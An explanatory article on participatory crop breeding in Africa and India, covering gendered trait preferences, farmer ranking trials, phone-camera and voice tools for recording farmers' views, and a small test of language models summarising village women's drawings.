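Men and women farmers want similar traits in the field but differ more over cooking and taste. In *Gender, rainfall endowment, and farmers' heterogeneity in wheat trait preferences in Ethiopia*, a survey of about 2,000 people, 81% of each sex wanted high yield. Good cooking and taste mattered to 32% of women and 26% of men, while men cared more about straw. The gap was wider among the 280 Ethiopian lentil farmers in *Trait preferences and lentil varietal adoption in central Ethiopia*, where over a third of women and 19% of men named taste. In *Gendered preferences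 for varieties and traits in Uganda's common bean value chain*, 41% of women and 27% of men gave taste as their reason for choosing one popular bean.

In the Ethiopian station trial, men and women scored wheat consistently, and the researchers combined their scores. But the farmers scored the wheat in flower, before it could be cooked. A trial that stops at harvest may find no difference between men's and women's scores because it ends before most of the women's work with the crop begins. Cassava researchers in Nigeria now have the person who normally processes the roots judge that stage, even if someone else signed up for the trial.

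Grouping farmers by characteristics other than sex can also be useful. *Market intelligence to understand groundnut preferences among Tanzanian farmers*, from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, describes trials in which 1,805 farmers tested 57 varieties over four seasons. The team grouped the farmers by their role in production, their access to markets and their experience, and the results led to the release of two varieties.

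### What the camera counts

Breeding programmes have often objected that rankings don't give yields in tonnes per hectare. *Participatory AI for inclusive crop improvement* (Lasdun, Güereña and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to take measurements with a phone. The Alliance's Artemis project trained image-recognition models to count bean plants and pods in photographs. The models' counts correlated with careful hand counts at 0.88 to 0.95 across the traits tested, and at 0.72 to 0.99 for plant counts alone, depending on the country and the type of photograph.

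The method took about 24 minutes a plot until technicians and engineers built a simple device that cut the time to under 30 seconds. Recent college graduates, working in their own villages, then collected images and hand counts from 480 trial sites in five Tanzanian districts. Sending trained technicians to that many farms every week would have been far too expensive.

The camera measures traits that breeders chose and already measured, and agronomists and data technicians labelled the photographs. The design team interviewed breeders, technicians and enumerators in Tanzania to find out what the tool should do. The title of CGIAR's account of the work, *How inclusive design is shifting power to farmers*, overstates what the camera does. The camera gives power to breeding programmes that could never afford drones, and farmers may gain if breeders start to select for real village conditions.

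The camera's consistency is useful for scoring disease, because the Alliance's own specialists gave noticeably different scores to the same beans. But the share of a leaf that is diseased doesn't show how much disease a farmer will tolerate. She may accept spotted leaves on a bean that sells well. Lasdun and colleagues are also collecting photographs to learn which visible signs farmers look for. That would bring farmers' judgement into the camera's assessments, but they report no results yet.

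### Turning speech into traits

Voice notes could capture more of the traits missing from the card than photographs could, since a farmer can mention any trait. In a sister project, NDIZI, researchers recorded interviews with Tanzanian trial farmers, mostly in Swahili, and began training software to transcribe them. A language model would then pick out the traits each farmer mentioned, score every variety on them and rank the traits by how often farmers mentioned them.

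NDIZI has since produced Sikia, an app that works offline and combines rankings, voice and photographs. *Farmers speak, NDIZI listens*, from the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, says the app is already connected to ClimMob and collecting farmers' comments. *Sikia*, a description of the app by its project lead, says that existing methods lose much of what farmers think or reduce it to simple rankings.

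Suppose the younger sister tells the app that bean B takes an extra bundle of firewood to cook and that her children leave it on the plate. The software might record "cooking time: 2 out of 5" and "taste: 2 out of 5". These scores are a fair summary, and much more than a card without those traits would hold, but they leave out the firewood. If she adds that she can pick B without trampling the maize, the app may have no trait for that.

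The Alliance's project page describes the output as "trait-level insights aligned with breeding workflows", and that alignment makes the answers usable. According to de Sousa and colleagues, ClimMob is adopting a standard vocabulary of crop traits so that its results can go straight into the breeders' databases. The sister's remarks will count only if they fit that vocabulary.

Ranking traits by how often people mention them is also risky. People tend not to mention what they take for granted, and a talkative farmer may count for more than a shy one. The software may also transcribe farming words incorrectly, as the chatbots did. Nothing warns anyone when a transcript is wrong, according to *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026), a paper by Digital Green staff and others.

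Still, if a machine doesn't process farmers' messages, often nobody listens to them. CGIAR's *Using automatic speech recognition to transcribe voice messages from African farmers* describes a 2022 radio dialogue on climate change that drew 9,317 audio comments, far more than the staff and volunteers could transcribe.

### Whose headings?

Sheshadri, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Analyzing Participatory Rural Appraisal Data*, tested language models on 20 drawings by groups of village women in several Indian states. In half of the drawings, the women had drawn their ideal village. In the others, they had placed problems in three circles, the inner for things they could change themselves, the middle for things they could change with help, and the outer for things beyond their control. The researchers gave photographs of the drawings to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o,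 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and asked for a table listing everything in them under preset headings such as health, environment and livelihood.

Some of the errors came from bad handwriting. One model transcribed "Can't build flower in our village" where the women had probably written "tower". Another error changed what the women had said about themselves. They had put helping old people in the inner circle, for things they could do alone, and the model moved it to the middle circle, for things they needed help with.

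The models also added and dropped subjects. One table listed dowry, with an explanation and a rating of how serious the community thought it was, though dowry did not appear in the drawing. Writing about Indian village women often discusses dowry, so the model may have taken the topic from its training data. All the models except Gemini left out "respect for girls".

This was a small test without field notes, and the paper rates the models only as high, medium or low. Current models are much stronger and would probably read "tower" correctly and invent less. But given the same instructions, they would still sort the women's ideas under the researchers' headings, as would a careful human assistant. The women's own way of grouping their problems was lost before any model processed the drawings.

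The researchers checked the tables against the drawings. They could also have read the tables back to the women, who would have spotted the dowry entry at once and might have objected to some of the headings. Sikia's users could similarly play a summary back to the farmer before saving it, and keep the recording so that someone can sort it differently later.

### Who fills the bags?

A farmer in a tricot trial can judge which of three varieties is best, but she usually has no influence over which three she gets. Breeders and other specialists write the protocol, based on a description of the variety they want to produce. de Sousa and colleagues acknowledge that breeding programmes tend to treat farmers in poorer countries as "providers of feedback rather than equal partners". They contrast this with the Netherlands, where potato farmers started breeding efforts themselves.

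Adoption figures suggest that the choice of varieties to test matters, because a better way of ranking varieties can't help much if none of them is what farmers want. In Central America, 20% of tricot farmers were still growing a variety from their trial three years later, compared with about 19% of farmers in older group-based trials. Some of the varieties were not yet on sale, which may have lowered both figures.

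Researchers also choose which farmers take part. The Ethiopian wheat trial accepted only people who grew wheat, owned their land and lived in the village all year. Those rules would have excluded the couple who grow wheat on the plot owned by the man in Indore.

Farmers have changed the design of some trials. Nigerian cassava growers asked to plant their preferred variety next to the three test plots so they could compare the new ones with one they knew, and the researchers agreed. In Ethiopia, 38 of the 41 wheats sent to farms were traditional types that farmers had scored highly at the stations.

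Nigeria also uses farmers' rankings in deciding which crop varieties to release. In 2022 it released a cowpea partly on the evidence of a tricot trial with 320 farmers. According to the Alliance's list of publications on *Digital inclusion*, the country has accepted tricot as on-farm testing for the release of new varieties, beginning with two types of cassava.

Farmers would have more influence if breeders consulted them before breeding anything. In Kenya and Uganda, researchers showed 2,400 farmers short videos in which a shopkeeper described maize varieties, some of which did not exist. There were eight varieties, and each farmer saw three and said which she would grow. One was for planting among other crops, which would have suited the two sisters, and another was for feeding chickens. The researchers had written all eight descriptions, so a farmer who wanted a different kind of maize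 could not choose it.
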